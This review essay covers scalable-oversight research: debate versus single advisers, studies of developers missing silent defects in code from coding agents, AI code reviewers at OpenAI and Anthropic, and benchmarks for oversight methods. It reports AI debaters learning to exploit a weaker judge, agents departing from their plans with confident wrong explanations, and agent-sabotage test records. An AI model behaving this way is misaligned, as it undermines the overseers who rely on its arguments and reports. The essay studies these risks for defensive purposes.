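Michael et al. and Khan et al. both compared debates with a single adviser. In the debates, one side argued for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. Both sides could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could rely on them. Carro et al. made the same comparison in 2026, but their debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

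| Study | Debaters and advisers | Genuine quotations | Correct with a single adviser | Correct with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 49% | 58% |

In Michael and colleagues' study, the debates were also a third shorter than the sessions with a single adviser. Of the errors judges made in debates, 46% happened because the honest debater missed a useful argument and 33% because the judge ended the debate too soon. Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these errors. The study was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added the single adviser several months after the debates had begun.

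Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as both debater and adviser, and found no difference between debate and a single adviser. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at debating or at deceiving people as an adviser. Khan and colleagues' results a few months later fit this explanation. They found a clear advantage for debate when they used a newer version of GPT-4 and selected the most persuasive of 16 arguments each time. Judges with no help were right 60% of the time.

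Making the *debaters* more persuasive also made an AI judge more accurate, the opposite of what happened with a single adviser. Selecting for persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. This makes sense if the truth is easier to support with quotations. A single adviser can leave out an inconvenient passage, but an opponent can quote it. (An opponent may still be unable to locate the error in a very long argument, but questions about short stories leave little room for one.)

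Carro and colleagues tested debate on real scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. The researchers made sure about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with an adviser. Only the first change was statistically significant.

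The improvement with debate is weak evidence that debate helps. The debate group started below 50%, so a debate that left everyone guessing would also have raised its accuracy, to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 people (57.6%) choosing correctly after the debate, and guessing could easily have produced that result. The difference between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance.

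In another group in the study, though, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after participants read a debate. They then discussed it with each other, which did not improve accuracy further. Across both groups, about 61% of the people who read a debate chose correctly, which is better than guessing. Those who were very confident afterwards (at least 85 on a scale of 100) were right 75% of the time. A developer could train on only these verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of the total.

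The lack of quotations may be why people did so much worse here than in the earlier studies. If two models make opposite claims about supersonic aircraft and the judge can't verify either, the judge has to go by which sounds more plausible. But the participants also had less practice. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept only the best 21 of 30, while Carro and colleagues recruited people online to judge a single debate each.

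Other results are mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with GPT-4o as a debater (70.1% correct) than as an adviser. Carro and colleagues cite experiments by Parrish and colleagues (2022) in which short debates did not make judges more accurate. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker AI judge. The training improved accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so having an opponent doesn't fully remove the incentive to persuade.

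The comparison with a single adviser also favours debate because researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only 50% of the time. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case. An ordinary assistant argues for the answer it considers best, and if that answer is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be more accurate than the judges in any of these debates. The experiments are therefore better evidence that debate protects people from a deceptive adviser than that it improves on an honest one.

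## Do these methods help people who supervise coding agents today?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged one short answer at a time. Developers who supervise coding agents now receive changes that span many files, faster than they can read them. They rely heavily on tests, and they fix many of the problems that AI reviewers point out. But there is little direct evidence that tests or AI reviews help them judge agents' code more accurately.

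Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a later securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of September's contributions above 90% and each engineer's daily output at more than 45 times the 2024 level, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The jump from 8 to 45 is so large that the two figures may measure slightly different things, and Anthropic says that lines of code overstate productivity. Still, if a colleague's output has grown 45-fold, a reviewer who read all of it in 2024 can now read only about 2% in the same time.

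Developers usually submit code as a *pull request*, a set of changes that someone else is supposed to review before it becomes part of the project. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) called this review a bottleneck and reported customers' complaints that many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team that builds Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has since said that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the agent's code.

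### Confident people who missed the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with some knowledge of Python six short tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

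In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a *blatant* defect, which made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent* defect, meaning that the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. For example, one function was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a $20 charge followed by a $20 refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example from the instructions would not necessarily reveal it, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge.

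The researchers distinguish three things that people might mean by oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate their thoroughness and their confidence.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to check it, such as running extra tests or rereading the requirements.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they actually find and fix the defect.

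Participants readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
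| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed another two defects without following this route.)

People most often fell short by checking the agent's work without checking anything specific. In 23 tasks, they did things like rerun an existing example or ask the agent to "check" its code. A well-chosen test or a specific critique could help by telling them where to look, but it wouldn't always be enough. In 9 of the 35 tasks where people had seen evidence that revealed a defect, they either didn't recognise the defect or failed to repair it.

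Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a slightly better sign of whether they had fixed a silent defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. Confidence hardly differed between the two outcomes.

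Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. Across the whole group, people moved their gaze less often in tasks where they fixed the silent defect, but this pattern did not hold up when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successes from failures either. People did spend longer on the defects they fixed, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. This doesn't prove that slower checking works better, because repairing a defect also takes time.

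Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their first results, though some of this may just be practice. In the second round, more of their checks exposed the defect and they recognised it more often when they saw it, although they didn't check more often.

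A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be misleading.

The 39% depends a lot on which defects the researchers chose, because the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants also knew that nothing serious depended on their code, and one said they would check more if the stakes were high. But a real pull request is much longer than one function, and developers may get less suspicious if their agent's code is usually right.

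### How developers check agents without prompting

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. All of them regularly used coding agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The study reports what the developers said they did, but it didn't measure how many errors they missed.

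Developers relied heavily on tests and often took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One explained that test results are easier to review than code. Another thought that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. That is hard to do when the agent also writes the tests, because model-written tests sometimes expect the faulty code's wrong output.

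Developers also used decomposition, but they mostly split the task themselves before the agent started. They gave the agent small pieces that affected few files and could be tested separately. This made the agent less likely to go wrong and its output easier to review. One developer came closest to splitting a finished solution by having the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request, to check whether the main components were there and connected properly.

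Many developers read the agent's plan and its summary of the changes, then skimmed the code. Some treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, which is risky because an agent can depart from its plan and give confident explanations that are wrong. Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

The developers trusted agents most in the areas they knew least about. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if the results were similar, although different models often make the same mistakes. But a third read and approved every line because colleagues would ask them in meetings exactly how the code worked.

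The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had some of the same habits. One assumed that the code was correct once the tests and required checks passed, and another asked the agent to write tests and then ran them.

The more elaborate forms of help from the laboratory studies seem to be rare in everyday work:

| Kind of help | Common | Apparently rare |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splitting the task before the agent starts | Having a model split a finished program for checking |
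| Test cases | Running a set of tests and reading the results | Using a tool that picks the most revealing input |
| Critiques | Reading an AI reviewer's comments, or asking the agent to check its work | Having a second model argue against the critique |

The last column is partly guesswork, since neither study was designed to count these methods. Critiques have probably become more common since the interviews, because developers don't have to ask for them if their organisation turns on an AI reviewer for every pull request.

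### What happens to AI reviewers' suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations, but the share across all projects is probably lower because the researchers picked projects that used AI reviewers a lot.

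Reviewers can propose replacement code that the author can apply directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the author later changed the same line, the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change remained when the project accepted the pull request. By this measure, authors adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers.

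AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, while people made only 25,673. Authors adopted a smaller share of the AI reviewers' suggestions but about the same number, roughly 14,600 compared with 14,500 from people. More than 73,000 of the AI reviewers' suggestions went unadopted.

The adoption rate measures how often authors apply suggestions, which can differ from how often the suggestions are correct. Suppose an AI reviewer points out that a program crashes on an empty list and suggests a fix, and the author agrees but repairs the crash in a different way. The suggestion counts as unadopted even though the critique was correct and useful. A wrong critique can also lead to an adopted suggestion, for example if the program already handled empty lists properly and the author applied the unnecessary fix without checking.

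The first case is common. The researchers sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The developer had fixed the problem differently in 24.0% of them and preferred a different design or style in another 10.2%. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7%, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the issue. These shares don't give a general error rate for AI reviewers, because about 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply.

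The study doesn't say how often the second case happens. To find out, someone would have to check whether the adopted suggestions were correct.

People and AI reviewers also suggested different things. Authors adopted 76% of the human suggestions that shared knowledge about the project, such as the new name of a renamed component, and AI reviewers made hardly any suggestions of this kind. For suggestions about defects, the gap in adoption was nearly as large as it was overall (53.7% against 16.7%), but people made only 616 of those and AI reviewers made 33,019. The gap may also have a social cause, since an author can freely ignore a bot but may have to explain ignoring a colleague, and may need that colleague's approval.

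### AI review at OpenAI and Anthropic

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. According to the paper, CriticGPT influenced the team's methods but was not suitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run the code, which helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms than a model that saw only the changed lines.

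They wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit is greater than the cost:

*P*(correct) × *C*<sub>saved</sub> − *C*<sub>verification</sub> − *P*(incorrect) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> > 0

Suppose a correct comment about a serious bug saves two hours, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 12% chance of being correct. If the bug is minor and fixing it saves only 10 minutes, the chance has to be at least 75%.

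Checking can take much longer than 5 minutes. In a talk about the system from *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code and learning only after an hour of work that the reviewer had been right. If checking takes an hour, even the comment about the serious bug needs at least a 54% chance of being correct to be worth the time. She also said that experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to assess the comments found it hard to tell whether the comments were correct, because the code wasn't theirs.

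OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs, because it expected developers to ignore a reviewer that raised too many false alarms. The automated checks that grade a model's code during training should instead catch as many errors as possible. They can be oversensitive, since no developer has to read the false alarms, and they can use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using the same checker for both review and training.

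Code authors at OpenAI respond to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments by changing the code. Neither this figure nor the 16.6% from open-source projects measures correctness, and the two aren't comparable because OpenAI counts any code change that addresses a comment, while Zhong, Noei and colleagues required the new code to resemble the suggestion and to remain in the accepted version.

The reviewer and the agent that writes much of the code are the same underlying model, so they could miss the same problems. OpenAI looked for signs of this. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent, compared with 53% for pull requests written by people, and the company concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. But this comparison covers only the comments that the reviewer made, not the bugs it missed. In another test, the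 reviewer's performance at finding known problems fell faster on the agent's code than on human code when it had less time to think. This test has a similar weakness, because an earlier AI reviewer had found the known problems and people had confirmed them.

Anthropic's figures are also encouraging but incomplete. The share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using its own AI reviewer. Engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, though they may not have checked and marked every one. Human reviewers still decide whether to approve a pull request.

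A better test is whether a reviewer finds bugs that are known to have caused trouble. Anthropic tried this with past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is useful, because these bugs had got past whatever checks were in place at the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would also have raised, or whether the engineers would have believed its warnings.

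OpenAI warns that teams might treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and Trębacz said in her talk that people had already begun to rely on the reviewer this way. OpenAI measures the harm from this reliance by how many problems still get through, and she said this was not a prominent issue so far.

### Is this scalable oversight?

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is no documented case of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI had published its account ten months earlier, and Trębacz introduced her talk as being about "scalable oversight in practice".

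The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. If scalable oversight includes critiques that help a person judge code, the claim is wrong, because OpenAI's reviewer is a documented case. If "protocols" means structured procedures such as debate or iterated amplification, the claim may well be right, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes using these in its engineering work.

The two companies' accounts also concern engineers who decide whether to accept code. They don't cover raters who use AI critiques when giving the verdicts that train a model, which is the use Saunders and colleagues and the CriticGPT team had in mind. Trębacz mentions that developers' reactions to the reviewer could provide extra training signals for recursive reward modelling, but doesn't describe a system that does this.

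Bodkin and colleagues also worry that even if an AI reviewer catches most bugs, the people in charge may no longer understand what they are approving. They propose that independent auditors question staff about samples of their work, without letting AI answer for them, and that a failed audit block any release that depends on that work. No laboratory has tried this yet.

### What field data can show about cause

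Records from real projects show what people do on a larger scale than any laboratory study can, but it's much harder to learn from them whether AI help improves people's decisions.

OpenAI reports that fewer of its accepted pull requests later need bug fixes. The AI reviewer may have caused this, but better coding models or a change in the kind of work people give to agents could also explain it. OpenAI doesn't report results for similar pull requests that the reviewer didn't check.

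Even the basic trends in human review are uncertain. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied agents' pull requests in public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people. But the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers became less careful with agents' code over time.

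The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

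Bodkin and colleagues studied reviewers' comments in projects from AI developers and other large organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for pull requests with signs of AI use. They see this as a hint that reviewers are paying less attention. But regular contributors were also submitting about 2.8 times as much code by the end, so the rate would have fallen by about the same amount if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The rate also fell, by 54%, for pull requests with no sign of AI use, though some of those probably contained undetected AI-written code.

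Dissanayake and colleagues had stronger evidence about cause because they decided which tasks had a silent defect and which had a blatant one. When people respond to a failed check but overlook a silent defect, the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of person who chose each task. But everyone had the same agent and tools, so even this experiment doesn't show how much a better test or critique would have helped.

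## Which method helps most when they are compared?

None of the experiments described so far gave the same judges the same tasks with all three kinds of help, and the separate studies can't be used to rank the methods because they measured different outcomes. Splitting programs into parts raised the share that non-experts repaired from 30% to 63.3%. With small test databases, people who couldn't program picked the right query for 75% of requests, while the model's own first choice was right for 59%. Critiques helped labellers find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

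These numbers measure different things: repaired programs, correct labels and flaws found. Someone could reject the cat-and-dog query without knowing how to repair it, or repair it but also wrongly change a correct query. The studies also had different participants, and each team chose tasks that suited its method.

A fair comparison would keep the tasks, the model and the kind of judge the same, and change only the help.

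### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a suitable design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. The participants are in much the same position as people who supervise an AI that knows more than anyone, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

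One example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed posts. Researchers could test whether people with no medical training can get only sound advice from it. These people might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stay consistent. Clinicians would then grade the advice, and if it was poor, the researchers would change the method and try again. The goal is a method that works the first time, before any expert has graded it.

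Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes, too little time to read the story. People who could chat with the model were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been without it.

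These results come from only four people per task, who each answered 100 questions. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group whose score without help was far higher than the others' (84% compared with 57% on the exams, and 89% compared with 49% on the stories). Both of those excluded had also beaten the model, and sandwiching requires people who know less than the model does.

The help in this experiment was ordinary conversation, which is the minimum any special tool has to beat. A sandwiching experiment could test whether the three kinds of help do better by having non-experts judge the same programs, first with a chat and then with each kind of help.

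Suitable tasks are getting harder to find, though. When Shi and colleagues screened more than forty datasets for a study of human and AI judgement, they most often rejected a dataset because a model already answered nearly everything in it correctly.

### Does a method favour the truth?

Even in a fair comparison, the judges' accuracy can be misleading. A judge who believes everything an honest, capable model says will usually be right, but provides no oversight, because they would believe a dishonest model just as readily.

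Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They run each method twice on the same question, once with a model that argues for the true answer and once with a model that argues for a false one. The *agent score difference* is

ASD = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives 1 both times, so the score is 0. A higher score means a stronger incentive for a model to tell the truth when its goal is to convince the judge.

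In their experiments, the researchers used a variant without logarithms, which equals 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>) and can be at most 2. In a study of critiques, this measure would show whether critiques help judges tell correct queries from faulty ones. Suppose judges without help give correct queries a 0.9 chance of being right and faulty ones 0.7, and critiques lower these numbers to 0.7 and 0.5. The judges would catch more faulty queries, but only because they trust all queries less, so the score would stay at 0.4. If critiques instead changed the numbers to 0.85 and 0.3, the score would rise to 1.1.

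Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues have not yet applied the measure to decomposition, test cases or critiques. They tested debate and some simpler methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 when the judge decided alone, 1.23 when it read a single argument, and only 0.28 to 0.37 when it could question a single adviser. Unlike this adviser, which was trying to win, the model in Bowman and colleagues' study was trying to be helpful, and conversation with it helped participants a great deal.

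The measure works only when researchers know the right answer and can instruct a model to argue convincingly for a wrong one. Arguments produced this way may not resemble how a capable model would deceive people on its own initiative. The measure is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, because a single piece of vulnerable code could cause serious harm.

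### Two ways for a check to fail

A score for the whole method doesn't show why it fails. Zhang and colleagues separate two causes in their mathematical model of a person who checks an AI's claim. The check may be unable to expose the error, or the person may carry it out badly. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a properly performed check, and *c* the chance that the person performs the check properly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a check that the person gets wrong. The chance that it passes is then at most

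1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This formula suits all three methods. The numbers below are invented to show how it works, and say nothing about which method is best.

| Check | Error escapes a proper check (*q*) | Person checks properly (*c*) | Error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the cat-and-dog query on the database with the two Alices | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| One part out of 20, picked at random, when a single part is wrong | 95% | 90% | 95.5% |
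| A critique by a critic that names the flaw 70% of the time | 30% | 80% | 44% |

The second check is easy to perform, but the person will usually be looking at the wrong part. Checking more parts would help, while better training for the judge would make little difference. In the case of the two Alices, the database works correctly and any mistake is the person's, so a clearer display or a second opinion would help more than a better database.

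The formula also shows that the existing results measure different things. APEL's participants picked the right output 72% of the time, which is an estimate of *c*. In Saunders and colleagues' study, 55% of the labellers who had critiques missed the planted flaw, which includes both kinds of failure. Researchers could make studies much easier to compare by reporting how often the help exposed the error and, when it did, how often the person recognised it.

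Zhang and colleagues use the two rates to work out when several small checks are better than one big one. In their example, a person wants to check a model's multiplication of two large tables of numbers (matrices). The person could redo the whole multiplication or run five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time.

| | Redo the multiplication | Five quick tests |
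|---|---|---|
| Wrong result passes a proper check | 0% | at most 50% per test |
| Person performs the check properly | 93.8% | about 99.2% per test |
| Wrong result accepted | at most 6.2% | at most 3.3% |
| Right result accepted | at least 93.8% | at least 91.1% |

If the person wants to accept no more than 5% of wrong results and reject no more than 10% of right ones, only the quick tests meet both targets. They reject slightly more right results, because a right result must pass five checks and the model may also fail to give an adequate answer in one of them. But the conclusion depends on how mentally demanding the full multiplication is assumed to be. If it were half as demanding, redoing the work would also meet both targets, because the chance of accepting a wrong result would fall to 3.4%. Zhang and colleagues chose these values themselves.

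The model is harder to apply to critiques and AI-written tests, because the limit on *q* has to hold whatever the AI does. A critic may catch 70% of the flaws in benchmark answers but far fewer in answers that an AI has learned to make convincing, so the critic's average catch rate in past evaluations is not enough to establish the limit.

### Suggested answers and subtasks on the same questions

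The study by Xu and colleagues comes closest to a head-to-head comparison. They looked for *complementarity*, meaning that a person and a model together judge better than either does alone. They compared subtasks with suggested answers, so the study includes decomposition but not test cases or critiques.

The researchers collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets. Some were factual questions, science questions, logic puzzles or questions about long stories. Others included a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work, and the task was to decide whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. More than 420 people recruited online, who were not experts in the subjects, also answered the questions. The researchers gave them no help, but let them search the web and use other AI tools as long as they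 didn't rely on AI alone.

One dataset was too easy for the model, and the researchers used part of the rest to tune their methods. On the remaining 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of three people was right 49.9% of the time.

The researchers offered help only on the questions about which the model was least confident. Two new groups answered these.

- 46 people saw *suggested answers*, the two that the model considered most likely, each with a short explanation.
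- 59 people received *subtasks*. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the parts on which its confidence was below 80%, and could change its other answers. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

On the 122 hard questions that the researchers kept for testing, individuals were right 28.4% of the time without help, 38.3% with suggested answers and 26.3% with subtasks. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time. (The paper's introduction says that both methods raised people's accuracy on these questions, but its own tables show a small drop for subtasks.)

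Suggested answers helped much less when three people voted. The majority was right on 43 questions without help and on 47 with suggestions.

| Type of question | Questions | Right without help | Right with suggested answers | Right with subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Long stories | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
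| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert academic questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deception | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

The 17 deception questions account for the whole difference between the totals. On the other 105 questions, the majority was right 34 times without help, 34 times with suggestions and 36 times with subtasks. Individuals did somewhat better on those questions with help. They were right 33% of the time with suggestions and 31% with subtasks, compared with 25% without help.

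### Why subtasks did well on some questions and badly on others

The subtask method got every deception question wrong because the model split up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about it. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The model was also confident about nearly all the subtasks in these conversations, so people had little to do. The result is therefore good evidence against this way of splitting tasks, but weak evidence against decomposition in general.

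The success on long stories is also weak evidence about people. The model answered 99.5% of those subtasks confidently enough that nobody else had to, and the final answers were right exactly as often as the model's own, so this result didn't depend on people contributing anything.

Fact search is a better example of complementarity. Many of these questions required several facts, such as the year a politician took office and what else happened that year. People had to answer about half of the subtasks, and could look up each fact separately. The method got 11 of the 20 questions right, more than either people without help or the model alone, but a lead of two questions could easily be chance.

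On GPQA, subtasks lowered accuracy by 41.7 percentage points, from six right answers to one. Most of these questions required considering several technical constraints at once, such as a molecule's structure and the measurements it would produce. In some cases the model answered every subtask confidently but still combined those answers into a wrong one. But the drop amounts to only five questions, and the score without help may have been inflated because the correct answer was always the first option, which favored anyone inclined to pick it.

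### Did people just follow the model?

Suggested answers helped mainly when the model was right. On questions the model answered correctly, individuals' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, meaning that people accepted suggestions without checking them properly. That is plausible, and some individual cases support it. On 15 of the 191 hard questions (including those used for tuning), most people were right without help, but most were wrong after seeing two wrong suggestions. Eight of these were fact-search questions, which people can usually answer by searching patiently online. People also seemed to favour the first suggestion even when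 the second was right. However, the plausible range for the gain was 6 to 29 points where the model was right and −2 to 13 where it was wrong. These ranges overlap, so the study doesn't firmly establish that the two gains differ.

Subtasks showed no such pattern. The paper's explanation is that people answered them without seeing the model's answers, but its descriptions of the method and the interface both say that participants saw the model's proposed answers. The interface description, which includes a screenshot, is the most specific of these accounts, so people probably did see the answers, in which case the explanation is wrong.

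The deception questions are another possible explanation. The model alone had answered 14 of the 17 correctly, and the subtask method got all of them wrong. These 14 are nearly a third of the 46 hard questions that the model got right, so they lower the subtask score on the questions where following the model would have raised it. People could therefore have relied heavily on the model for the other questions without producing the pattern that the researchers were looking for.

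### How much the study could detect

Xu and colleagues also tried combining human and model answers, using the model's answer when the model was confident and the human answer otherwise. The best version was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone. The researchers estimate that their study had only 5.4% power to detect a difference that small. This means that if the difference is real, a study of this size would find it statistically significant about 5.4% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no difference.

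That figure is for the combined answers on all 952 questions. The comparison between suggestions and subtasks used only 122 questions, with as few as four from a single dataset, so it gives little evidence about which kind of help suits which task.

People were right and the model wrong on 85 of the 952 questions, but the model was confident about most of these, and the best method of combining their answers left only nine of them to people. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. If developers ask for human judgement only when a model is unsure, people will never see many of the errors they could have caught, however good their assistance is.

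### A larger follow-up

Shi and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first study, tested improved versions of both methods in 2026. They used 416 raters and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Up to three suggested answers now appeared in random order, so that raters would not simply favour the first. For the subtasks, the model had to state the overall goal and explain how each one related to it.

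| | No help | Suggested answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three raters correct, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct where Claude Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Correct where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The raters who had help corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but they also agreed with the model more often when it was right. These effects roughly cancel out if the goal is accurate labels, but the help makes oversight worse, because the raters are there to catch the model's errors.

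The new subtasks fixed the failure on deception. On 106 records of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task, raters were correct about 61% of the time without help, 66% with suggestions and 72% with subtasks. But Gemini, which wrote the subtasks, also scored 72% on its own.

Some subtasks simply repeated the whole question. In one case, raters had to choose the better of two replies to a user who had asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The user had preferred the first reply, and all three raters without help chose it too. The other three raters saw subtasks that the model had filled in. One was "Which option is better overall?", with the second reply entered as the answer, and all three chose the second reply. Raters could not see the earlier conversation, so the second reply may have been a reasonable choice. On another set of questions, about different cultures, the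 model had filled in 96% of the subtasks.

Showing the suggested answers in random order did not solve the problem either. When the suggestion the model ranked highest was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying and 16% of the time in a dataset about which reply people prefer.

These results can't establish that subtasks are better than suggested answers. Claude Sonnet wrote the suggestions and Gemini wrote the subtasks, so the difference could come from the models. The researchers also have no record of assigning people to the groups at random. The fall in corrected errors is more convincing, because it is large and appears with both methods and both models.

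### Evidence without a verdict

The form of the help may matter as much as the method. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked whether an AI's statements were factually correct. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. When it showed only search results and the relevant evidence, their trust better matched the assistant's reliability.

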